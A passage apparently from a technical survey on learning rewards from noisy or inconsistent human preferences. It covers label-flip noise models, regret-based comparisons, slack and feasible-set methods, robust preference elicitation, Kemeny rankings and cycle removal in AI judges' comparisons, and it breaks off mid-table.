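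The likelihood stays the same if we replace ε with 1 − ε and reverse the preference, so we can't use the votes on a pair to distinguish a case where A is better from one where B is better and most annotators got it wrong. To tell these cases apart, Xu and colleagues rely on networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. They train the flip model first, using what the chatbot has learned early in training. When they skipped this step in one test, accuracy fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

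In their main experiments, the researchers flipped labels artificially, using a randomly chosen rule based on features of the answers to select the pairs. They also varied the share of flipped labels. The table gives accuracy on unflipped test pairs for Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative loss | Corrected loss | Item-dependent flips |
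|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Losses that assume a constant flip rate helped a little at first, but at 40% the corrected loss did worse than ordinary DPO. The item-dependent method did far better. The larger Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gain at 40%, from 65.0% to 78.9%.

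But these flips suited the method unusually well. The rule that made them was also a logistic regression, and the method was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests the flips were easy to recognize. With no added flips, the method was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO, yet with either method, the trained chatbot's answers beat those of its starting model about 67% of the time.

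In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also flipped labels artificially, but trained reward models on labels for single answers rather than comparisons. Their method leaves out a set share of labels, choosing those that clash with the labels of similar texts. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, while a standard correction for flipped labels reduced it only to 0.083. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model improved its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.727 to 0.745.

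Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to look for wrong labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If all the flagged labels in SHP were wrong, the dataset's labels would be almost useless. But tools like this flag labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability, so a high figure may just mean that the classifier can't predict people's preferences. The researchers ran their training experiments on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels because they needed trustworthy test labels. Artificial flips always have the advantage over real disagreement that the experimenter knows the right answer.

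### Regret instead of summed reward

Apparent noise can also come from a wrong assumption about what people are judging. When people compare short clips of a robot or a game character, most learners assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior, a quantity called regret. If actions have predictable results,

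regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on. The log odds of preferring one clip to another equal the second clip's regret minus the first's.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts four steps from its destination. In the first clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in the second it drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2. The regret of the first is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip, while the summed-reward model predicts an even split. If a learner using the summed-reward model allows only one fixed reward per step, both clips have the same total whatever that reward is, so the learner must treat the preference as noise.

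The summed-reward model can also miss the goal entirely. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the larger sum, so votes between such clips can't be used to tell −1 per step from +1. The difference matters because a van that earns 1 point per step does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal behavior, and that comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't.

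They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The average loss in predicting their choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. When the learner had few comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often. With many comparisons, both models always led to near-perfect driving. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than random driving. The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognize the best move when they see it.

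*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner recovers the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

Another option is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing people the relevant totals or training them brought their choices close to either model. Rewording the question also helped in some cases. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices matched neither model, perhaps because the process was too tiring.

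These distinctions matter little for most chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training usually treats a whole answer as a single step, which removes most of the difference between the models. Either model would give each investment answer one number, so neither could reproduce the cycle.

### When averaging works

Collecting more votes removes errors that are independent and don't favor either answer, such as random flips. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench only from 84.3% to 75.7%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when random swaps affected 16% of the labels for one network and 33% for a larger one. Bradley–Terry training should do roughly this, since a flip rate of ε multiplies small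 log odds by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 25%, this halves the log odds but doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

Noise can still strengthen a network's own biases. In the same experiments, the correlation between an answer's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about which answer is better, so the bias toward length came from the network or its training.

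When annotators share a bias, more votes make the wrong conclusion more certain. Suppose A is really better than C, but C's friendly tone leads 60% of annotators to choose it. C then wins a majority 63% of the time with ten votes and 97% of the time with a hundred. Shared biases can come from working conditions as well as from the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in annotators' state while they work systematically distort their labels, and whether that distortion carries over into the reward model.

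A bias can leave no contradictions in the votes to detect. Xing shows that if annotators add a fixed bonus to each answer for its format or length, Bradley–Terry can fit their votes perfectly. If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, but annotators give B a bonus of 1.5 for its length, rewards of 2 for A and 2.5 for B reproduce the votes and rank the worse answer first. The log odds sum to zero around every cycle, and the annotators agree with each other as much as Bradley–Terry predicts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern, because it identifies bad labels by their inconsistency with the rest.

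## Keeping every judgment but loosening it

Noise models depend on an assumption about where people make mistakes. A learner can avoid this assumption by treating each judgment as a constraint on the rewards and letting the rewards violate it by some amount, called slack. It then looks for the rewards that need the least slack. The learner doesn't delete or reverse any judgment, although the final ranking may still contradict some of them.

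### Two ways to penalize slack

To keep equal rewards from satisfying every judgment, we require each winner to lead by at least 1. With slacks s₁, s₂ and s₃, none of them negative, the majorities in the three-answer example become

r(A) − r(B) ≥ 1 − s₁
r(B) − r(C) ≥ 1 − s₂
r(C) − r(A) ≥ 1 − s₃

The left sides add up to zero, so the slacks must add up to at least 3. The learner can only choose how to divide the slack among the three judgments. We weight each slack by its judgment's vote margin, which is 4 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for C over A.

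| Penalty | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s₁ + 4s₂ + 2s₃ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4s₁² + 4s₂² + 2s₃² | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

Under the first penalty, the third unit of slack on a judgment adds as much to the total as the first, so the solution with the smallest total puts all 3 units on the judgment with the lowest weight, C over A. A then leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, as required, but C trails A by 2 instead of leading by 1.

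Under the squared penalty, adding slack to a judgment raises the penalty at a rate proportional to the judgment's weight times the slack it already has. The total penalty is lowest when this product is the same for every judgment. Here a judgment with weight 4 gets a slack of 0.75 and one with weight 2 gets 1.5, so the product is 3 for each. All three judgments are loosened, and the gaps between neighboring answers shrink to 0.25.

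If the weights were equal, the first penalty would be the same for every way of dividing the 3 units. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would be no better than three equal rewards or rewards that put C first. Minimizing the squared penalty would give each judgment one unit, which makes all three rewards equal.

The solution under the first penalty can also change abruptly. C over A would take all the slack at a weight of 3.9 but none at 4.1. The squared penalty's solution changes smoothly, but it can reverse more majorities. If C had beaten A by 8–2, for a margin of 6, the slacks would be 1.125, 1.125 and 0.75. The answers would then rank C, B, A, reversing two 7–3 majorities to keep the 8–2 one. The first penalty would allow solutions that reverse only one majority.

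The first penalty makes more sense if a single judgment is badly wrong, and the second if all of them are slightly off. The votes don't show which is the case.

The required lead is also arbitrary, and it affects how the chatbot behaves. With the same training penalty as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the chatbot would give answer A more than 99.9% of the time under the first set of rewards and 92% under the second. With the same votes, halving the required lead would halve all the rewards and lower the 92% to 73%.

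### One slack for all comparisons

Instead of choosing a single reward function, a learner can keep every one that satisfies the loosened constraints. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, do this for comparisons between sequences of actions. They keep all reward functions with values from −1 to 1 for which

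reward of rejected option − reward of chosen option ≤ ε

holds for every comparison. The constraints are linear, so standard software can search the feasible reward set efficiently, and the method needs no model of how people make mistakes.

Kim and colleagues introduced the slack ε because minimizing the violations directly can push every reward to zero when feedback conflicts. But no value of ε works well in the three-answer example. If ε is negative, each preferred answer must lead by a margin, and no reward function satisfies every constraint. If ε is zero, only equal rewards do. If ε is positive, however small, all six rankings are allowed, because the slack limits only how far a reward function can go against a judgment, and any three rewards within ε of each other stay within that limit.

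The learner therefore needs another way to choose among the remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues suggest maximizing the difference in reward between an expert's behavior and behavior known to be poor, such as random actions. When people also say how much better one option is, the learner can require that option's reward to be strictly higher.

Kim and colleagues also bound how often a surviving reward function will violate a new comparison by ε or more. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.9%. The proof uses an inequality that assumes the reward function is fixed in advance, but the learner picks one after seeing the data, so the real guarantee should be weaker. A constant reward also meets the bound for any positive ε, because it never violates a comparison.

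In simulations with ten states and two actions, the method's error fell faster than a Bradley–Terry learner's as the number of comparisons grew. But the simulated evaluators always preferred the sequence with the higher reward, so their feedback contained no contradictions. To set ε in practice, the researchers suggest starting high and lowering it until the feasible set becomes trivial or empty. With the three-answer votes, the feasible set would go from all six rankings straight to none.

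### Demonstrations with declared shortfalls

Slack has a more natural meaning for demonstrations, where it can represent how far a person falls short of the best possible behavior. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator comes with a declared shortfall, an upper limit on this gap. A reward function is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

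best achievable reward − demonstrator's reward ≤ declared shortfall

The learner builds a feasible reward set for each demonstrator and keeps the reward functions that belong to every set. To give shortfalls a common scale, the researchers require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

Suppose one financial adviser answers the $5,000 question with A and another answers it with C. If both have a declared shortfall of zero, A and C must tie for the highest reward. If the second adviser's declared shortfall is 0.2 instead, A's reward can exceed C's by up to 0.2.

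Like a new comparison, a new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. It shrinks exactly when the newcomer's declared shortfall is smaller than their actual shortfall under at least one reward function still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage:

declared shortfall < (share of time in new state–action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited)

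To see why, consider a reward function that divides the total reward equally among the pairs already visited and gives nothing elsewhere. It makes every earlier demonstrator optimal, so it is in the set. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the newcomer falls short by 0.2/50 = 0.004. Any smaller declared shortfall rules out this reward function.

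The learner can also recover suitable rewards when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and their declared shortfalls are nearly exact. Declaring a shortfall much larger than the real one does not rule out the true reward, but it rules out few wrong ones.

The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the traveler. They measured how far the best route under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so a lower score is better. They compared the method with maximum-entropy learning, a noise model that applies Boltzmann choice to demonstrations.

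| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared shortfalls | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Declared shortfalls | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

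In the second case, no demonstrator ever becomes competent, yet the feasible-set method learns a good reward by combining what each one knows. The noise model barely improves because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems requiring up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers replaced the hard constraints with a penalty on squared violations, then measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The noise model averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

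These results depend less on accurate declarations than the theory does. The theory assumes that the declared shortfalls don't exclude any of the reward functions the learner is trying to recover, but the researchers set the shortfall to 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all twenty portals. When the true limits are unknown, they recommend tuning the declared limits, starting with mild values and tightening them.

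If a declared shortfall is too small, the learner can discard the true reward function without any warning, because the feasible set never becomes empty. It always contains constant rewards, which make all behavior equally good and every shortfall zero. Conflicting demonstrations therefore only push the set toward rewards that give little guidance on what to do. Kim and colleagues deal with constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward function that most favors the demonstrators over a poor baseline, which helps only if the set still contains something better than a constant reward.

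The method also ignores how many people behave in a given way. Kim and colleagues show that this can help when one demonstrator is almost perfect and many others always take the wrong action. A noise model can then favor a reward function that fits the majority, while a declared shortfall of 1 for each of the others rules out no reward function. But a single demonstrator whose declared shortfall is too low can exclude the true reward function, no matter how many accurate ones disagree.

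### Grading rewards instead of rejecting them

A feasible set treats a reward function that narrowly misses a constraint the same as one that misses it badly. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) illustrates the problem with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right.

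They instead grade each reward function by the expert's shortfall under it, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. A learner can then accept every reward function graded at or below some threshold. A threshold of zero gives the original feasible set, and a higher threshold gives a larger set.

Grading matters most when an expert is nearly always consistent. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions in 1,000 equally common situations. Each permitted reward function gives the first action a value w from −1 to 1, which is the same in every situation, and gives the second action 0. If the expert always takes the first action, any w from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert takes the second action in one situation, only w = 0 fits, and the learner can no longer tell which action is better. With grades, w = 1 has a shortfall of only 0.001, while w = −1 has a shortfall of 0.999.

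Lazzati and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that learning the exact feasible set can require observing the expert in every situation, which is impossible in large environments. Estimating the grade of a given reward function can take far less data. Their algorithm estimates the best achievable reward by exploring the environment, then subtracts the expert's average reward.

But the grades depend on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward halves the shortfall without changing any preference, and a constant reward makes the shortfall zero, which earns a perfect grade. For an imperfect expert, Lazzati and colleagues allow a lower limit on the shortfall as well as an upper one, and grade a reward function by how far the expert's shortfall lies outside that range. If the lower limit is above zero, a constant reward no longer gets a perfect grade, but the learner must then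 know that the expert made mistakes.

### A budget for total inconsistency

Sometimes a decision can't wait until the learner has found the right reward function. Preference robust optimization, a method from operations research, keeps every utility function that fits a person's answers and chooses the option with the best worst-case result across those functions. If the answers conflict, the method lets the functions violate them by a limited total amount, called the budget.

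In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply this to a health authority that divides a fund among eight projects, with benefits for children's health and cancer care. They simulated an official with a known utility function who answered questions about pairs of lotteries. When the answers were consistent, asking more questions raised the value the method could guarantee from 0.312 to 0.335, close to the 0.339 achievable with full knowledge of the utility function. When they raised the budget for inconsistency from 0 to 1, the guaranteed value fell, because a larger budget admits more utility functions and the worst case among them is worse.

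The three-answer example shows how much the size of the budget matters. The table uses the same required lead and weights as before, and the budget limits 4s₁ + 4s₂ + 2s₃.

| Budget | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 | None |
| Exactly 6 | Only those with gaps of 1 and 1 |
| Between 6 and 8 | All rank the answers A, B, C |
| Between 8 and 10 | Some put B first, but none put C above A |
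| More than 10 | Every ranking is possible |

Moving a unit of slack from C over A to A over B adds 2 to the weighted total slack, so A's guaranteed lead over B falls from 1 with a budget of 6 to 0.5 with a budget of 7, and disappears at 8. A cautious learner could justify choosing A only within this narrow range. It can find the lower end by minimizing the weighted total, then set the budget slightly higher. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) similarly suggests basing the tolerated error on the optimal value of the original problem.

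*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) points out that a budget on total slack excuses a wrong answer only when the person's preference was marginal, since a large violation would use up too much of the budget. But someone who misreads a question may answer wrongly even when they strongly prefer one option. Wu and colleagues also tried limiting the number of wrong answers, which allows errors of any size.

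Neither kind of budget fixes a model that is wrong about how people choose. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example of someone who follows cumulative prospect theory, distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. If the analyst assumes this person maximizes expected utility, the resulting set can exclude their true utility function.

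*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) compared people's choices between pairs of budget allocations with several utility models, two at a time. In 58.2% of cases, a participant's answers fitted neither model. Over half the participants remained inconsistent even when the researchers excused choices between allocations whose utilities differed by up to 15%, so most of these failures can't be explained as close calls. The researchers had chosen pairs on which the two models disagreed, however, so the models might do better on ordinary choices.

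## Finding the smallest change that restores consistency

Adding slack keeps every judgment in the data but lets the rewards violate some of them. A minimal repair instead removes, reverses or weakens as few judgments as possible to make the data consistent. A developer can then fit a reward function to the repaired data and see exactly which judgments the repair overrides.

### Conflicts and repairs

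The three majorities in the three-answer example form a smallest conflicting set because they cannot all hold, but any two can. Removing any one of them is therefore a repair, and counting judgments gives no reason to prefer one repair to another.

When there are several conflicts, finding a smallest conflicting set is not enough to find a smallest repair. Suppose we add an answer D, and majorities prefer B to D and D to A. There are now two cycles, one through A, B and C and another through A, B and D. Removing C over A ends only the first, but removing A over B ends both because they share that preference. Removing C over A and D over A together would also end both cycles. That repair is larger, even though neither removal would be enough without the other.

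"Smallest" can therefore mean either the fewest judgments or a set in which every removal is needed to restore consistency. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2002), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, look for every set of the second kind, up to a chosen size. (MCDA is multicriteria decision aiding, the field behind the sorting software described earlier.) They do this because people may prefer to give up two judgments they care little about rather than one that matters to them.

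### Counting votes: the Kemeny ranking

Counting votes instead of majorities breaks the tie. The table shows how many of the thirty votes each ranking contradicts.

| Ranking | A against B | B against C | C against A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |

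The ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is called the Kemeny ranking. Every ranking contradicts at least the ten minority votes, and each majority it reverses adds that majority's margin to the total. A, B, C is the Kemeny ranking here because it reverses only the 6–4 majority, with its margin of 2.

When every pair has a majority and the majorities contain no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows all of them. This avoids the error in the earlier example of uneven attention, where Bradley–Terry ranked B above A although A won their direct comparison. When the majorities do form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking can still depend on how often the developer asks about each pair. If twenty people had compared C with A and split 12–8, the three leading rankings would tie, each contradicting 18 votes. Using vote shares instead of counts removes this effect, but it gives a pair with two votes as much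 influence as a pair with two hundred.

The Kemeny ranking is also the likeliest one under a particular noise model. As Liu and colleagues note in *Voting with the Graph*, that model is the one Colin Mallows published in 1957. It assumes a true ranking, and each pair that a person orders differently makes that person's ranking less probable by the same factor. For separate votes, the matching assumption is that every vote has the same chance q of being wrong, whichever pair it concerns. A ranking that contradicts d of n votes then has likelihood

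q^d × (1 − q)^(n − d)

As long as q is below one half, a ranking that contradicts fewer votes has a higher likelihood. If q is 40% and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of only 42%, while B, C, A and C, A, B have 19% each. With a hundred votes per pair in the same proportions, the probability of A, B, C rises above 99.9%. But a constant error rate can hardly explain a cycle that persists over so many votes, so the extra votes also make the model itself less plausible.

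### Searching for the fewest deletions

Computer scientists call the general problem the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser, and the aim is to delete the fewest arrows, or those with the lowest total weight, so that no cycle remains. For any ranking, deleting every arrow that points from a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one removes all cycles. The best ranking is the one that requires the smallest deletion, so with vote margins as weights, the problem is the same as finding the Kemeny ranking.

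Ten options can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two quintillion. Better search methods avoid checking every ranking, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Most recent work on language models therefore uses a fast approximation that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. It builds a ranking from both ends:

1. Move any option with no losses to the front and any option with no wins to the back.
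2. If there is no such option, move the one with the most wins minus losses to the front.
3. Repeat with the remaining options, then delete the comparisons that contradict the finished ranking.

In the three-answer example, each answer has one win and one loss, so the starting choice is arbitrary. Starting with A deletes the majority for C over A, while starting with C deletes the majority for B over C. If the method weights each majority by its margin, A scores 4 − 2 = 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so the method places A first and finds the Kemeny ranking.

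The method can also miss the smallest change. If B had beaten C by 9–1 instead of 7–3, B would have the highest score, 8 − 4 = 4, and go first. The method would then rank the answers B, C, A and delete the 7–3 majority for A over B, although deleting the 6–4 majority for C over A would be enough. There is little need to take this risk with small groups of answers, because a computer can check every possible ranking. Eight answers have only 40,320.

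### Listing every repair

Mousseau and colleagues designed their method for one person who adds judgments one at a time, each a linear inequality on the weights of a model. When a new judgment leaves no weights that satisfy every judgment, dropping it always restores consistency. The method looks for older judgments that the person could drop instead.

One of their two algorithms gives each older judgment i a switch yᵢ, which is 0 if the judgment stays and 1 if it goes:

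(left side of judgment i) + M × yᵢ ≥ required value

M is a number so large that the inequality always holds when the switch is 1. Standard software finds weights and switches that satisfy all the constraints, including the new judgment, with as few switches on as possible. The algorithm records the judgments whose switches are on as a repair, adds a rule against dropping the same set again, and repeats the search until no repair of the permitted size is left.

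The other algorithm computes how close the model can come to satisfying the new judgment while still satisfying the older ones. In a worked example, seven older constraints are consistent, and an eighth requires a certain sum to be at least 55. Under the first seven, the sum can reach only 52.86. Constraints 2 and 3 together impose this limit, so any repair that keeps the eighth must drop at least one of them. The algorithm creates a branch for dropping each one, finds which constraints now limit the sum, and branches again.

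| Constraints dropped | Highest possible sum | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.86 | No |
| 2 | 54.35 | No |
| 3 | 53.23 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 70.00 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 57.18 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 53.50 | No |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 54.44 | No |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 55.12 | Yes |

The person can therefore drop the eighth constraint, either of two pairs, or a set of four.

An example of the method uses data adapted from a real bank and an invented dialogue. A decision maker is sorting 39 firms into five categories by their risk of failure, and wants to add that firm 31 belongs in category 2, the second riskiest. This conflicts with earlier statements, but changing any one of three judgments would restore consistency. The decision maker could move firm 31 to a safer category, move firm 1 out of the safest category, or withdraw the statement that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 4. The decision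 maker chooses to allow firm 31 in category 2 or 3.

Next, the decision maker wonders why the model does not put firm 39 in category 3. Adding that judgment creates another conflict, and moving firm 1 is again one of the possible repairs. A judgment that appears in repeated repairs is worth reconsidering, even if the person kept it the first time.

### Weakening judgments and weighing confidence

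In the bank example, the decision maker weakened a judgment instead of deleting it. Mousseau and colleagues allow this in their search in the 2006 paper where a person's placements of eleven alternatives fit no combination of weights and threshold. They keep the seventeen original constraints and add every weaker version, such as "category 4 or above" for an alternative placed in category 5, which brings the total to 41. The same algorithms then find repairs that widen placements only as far as necessary.

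There are eleven repairs with nothing to spare. The smallest drops eight constraints, which amounts to widening five placements:

| Alternative | Original categories | Widened categories |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| 26 | 5 | 3–5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 31 | 5 | 4–5 |
| 35 | 1–2 | 1–3 |

The largest repair drops all 25 lower limits on the categories. A model could then satisfy the remaining constraints by putting every alternative in the lowest category. The repair works only if all 25 are dropped, but nobody would want it, so a list of repairs is only useful if someone judges them.

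The researchers ask how sure the person is of each judgment so that they can list the more acceptable repairs first. The search starts with repairs that change only the least certain judgments, and allows changes to more certain ones only when those repairs run out. In their example, the person is absolutely confident about one placement, quite confident about four and not so confident about six, and no repair is confined to those six. The smallest repair no longer comes first, because it widens the placement of alternative 35, the only one the person is absolutely confident about. The first repair on the new list leaves that placement unchanged but widens seven others.

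Another option is to give each constraint a penalty that rises with confidence and rank the repairs by total penalty. Either way, the software only ranks the repairs, and the person chooses one.

Weakening a judgment does not always remove the contradiction. In the three-answer example, replacing "C is better than A" with "C is no worse than A" fails because the other two majority judgments together imply that A is strictly better than C.

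### When a new judgment arrives

Philosophers and computer scientists study a similar problem called belief revision: what should someone stop believing when they learn something that contradicts their beliefs? Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard rules in 1985. The person must accept the new information, end up with consistent beliefs, and keep all their old beliefs if the new information is consistent with them. When they have to give something up, they choose by entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant they are to abandon them.

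Under these rules, the order in which judgments arrive can change the result. Suppose the learner measures entrenchment by vote margin and receives the three majorities one at a time. If C over A comes last, the learner must accept it and give up either A over B or B over C, which are equally entrenched, so C ends up above A. If B over C comes last, the learner gives up C over A, the least entrenched judgment, and ranks the answers A, B, C.

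Giving priority to the newest judgment makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but little sense when the votes come from different people, because casting a vote later doesn't make it more accurate. Mousseau and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the new judgment be removed like any other. Their confidence levels serve the same purpose as entrenchment.

### How far from consistent?

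The size of the smallest repair also measures how inconsistent a set of choices is. Economists have several such measures for the shopping data described earlier, in which buying one basket when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the one bought. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four of them.

Suppose a shopper spends $100 on basket X in week one, when basket Y would have cost $95. In week two the shopper spends $100 on Y, when X would have cost $80. The two purchases form a cycle.

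| Measure | What it reports | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of purchases that are consistent together | 0.50 |
| Afriat's index | Share to which we must shrink the budgets to end all cycles | 0.95 |
| Money pump index | Share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the cycle | 0.125 |
| Minimum cost index | Cheapest set of revealed preferences to remove, as a share of spending | 0.025 |

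The Houtman–Maks index counts purchases, so having to drop one of two looks serious. Afriat's index reflects how much money is at stake. Y was only 5% cheaper than X in week one. If we ignore differences that small, the week-one purchase no longer reveals a preference, which removes the cycle. The money pump index adds the $5 difference in week one to the $20 difference in week two and divides by the $200 spent. The minimum cost index weights the feedback arc set by money, so removing the week-one preference costs $5 out of $200.

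The same choice of units affects judgments about chatbots. In the three-answer example, the largest consistent share is 67% if we count majorities (two out of three) and 60% if we count votes (18 out of 30).

Chen and colleagues calculated these measures for 1,055 supermarket customers, using both an experiment in which each person made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two risky accounts and the same person's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. Afriat's index averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. This is a reason not to use an annotator's consistency on one kind of task to weight their votes on another.

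A high score can also arise by chance. The researchers compared each person's index with the scores of 10,000 reshuffled versions of their choices. In the experiment, 77% of people were more consistent than at least 95% of their reshuffled versions. In the supermarket, only 23% were, even though the average score was slightly higher.

### Repairing the comparisons of AI judges

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues automatically repair cycles in an AI judge's comparisons while training a chatbot. The judge compares all the answers in a small group, then the greedy method ranks them and deletes the comparisons that contradict its ranking. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining comparisons.

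If the judge's choices form a single cycle of three, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three rewards are zero before the repair. Afterward they are 1, 0 and −1, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which answer gets the 1. Larger groups give the method more evidence about which choice is wrong. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and wrongly prefers the worst of ten answers to the best. Each of the eight answers in between completes a cycle with this mistake if the judge compares it correctly with both, which happens 64% of the time. The mistake therefore belongs to about five cycles of three on average, while the correct comparison would belong to about 0.3.

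This works only for large mistakes, because when two answers are next to each other in the true ranking, a wrong comparison between them belongs to no more cycles on average than a right one.

In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and a judge that was right 70–90% of the time, 85% of the comparisons the method deleted were mistakes, compared with 20% of comparisons picked at random. But every simulation had a true ranking, so none tested whether the method wrongly deletes comparisons that belong to a genuine cycle.

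The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B with several treatments of the judge's cycles and measured its performance on Arena-Hard, averaging five runs of each.

| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (reward is the win rate) | 51.6 |
| Random deletion | 51.6 |
| Reversing the conflicting comparisons | 51.0 |
| HodgeRank (the least-squares scores described earlier) | 52.5 |
| Greedy deletion | 52.9 |

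The scores typically varied by about a point between runs, so the 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is no evidence that deletion is better. The gain over no treatment is more credible but small.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add up several judges' preferences for each pair of answers and use the totals as weights. They then remove cycles by deleting a set of comparisons with low total weight, using the method of Eades and colleagues, and rank each answer by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of comparisons. They used this procedure with three small judges to choose among ten answers from a larger model, Qwen2-72B. The chosen answers averaged 56.1 across five benchmarks with the cycles removed and 54.9 without that step. Each judge alone, also without that step, averaged 52.0 to 52.7, so pooling the judges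 helped more than removing the cycles did.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the true preferences with high probability if the judges err independently and less than half the time. This guarantee is weak for a panel of three. With ten answers in a strict order and a 20% error rate, their formula requires 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success. Language models' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the models learn from similar data and tend to share biases, such as favoring long answers.

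### Deleting or reversing?

A repair can change the learned rewards more than its size suggests. The table shows the Bradley–Terry rewards for the three-answer votes after different treatments of the pair A and C, with the chatbot trained under the same penalty as before.

| Treatment of the A–C votes | Rewards of A, B and C | Predicted share preferring A to C | How often the chatbot gives A |
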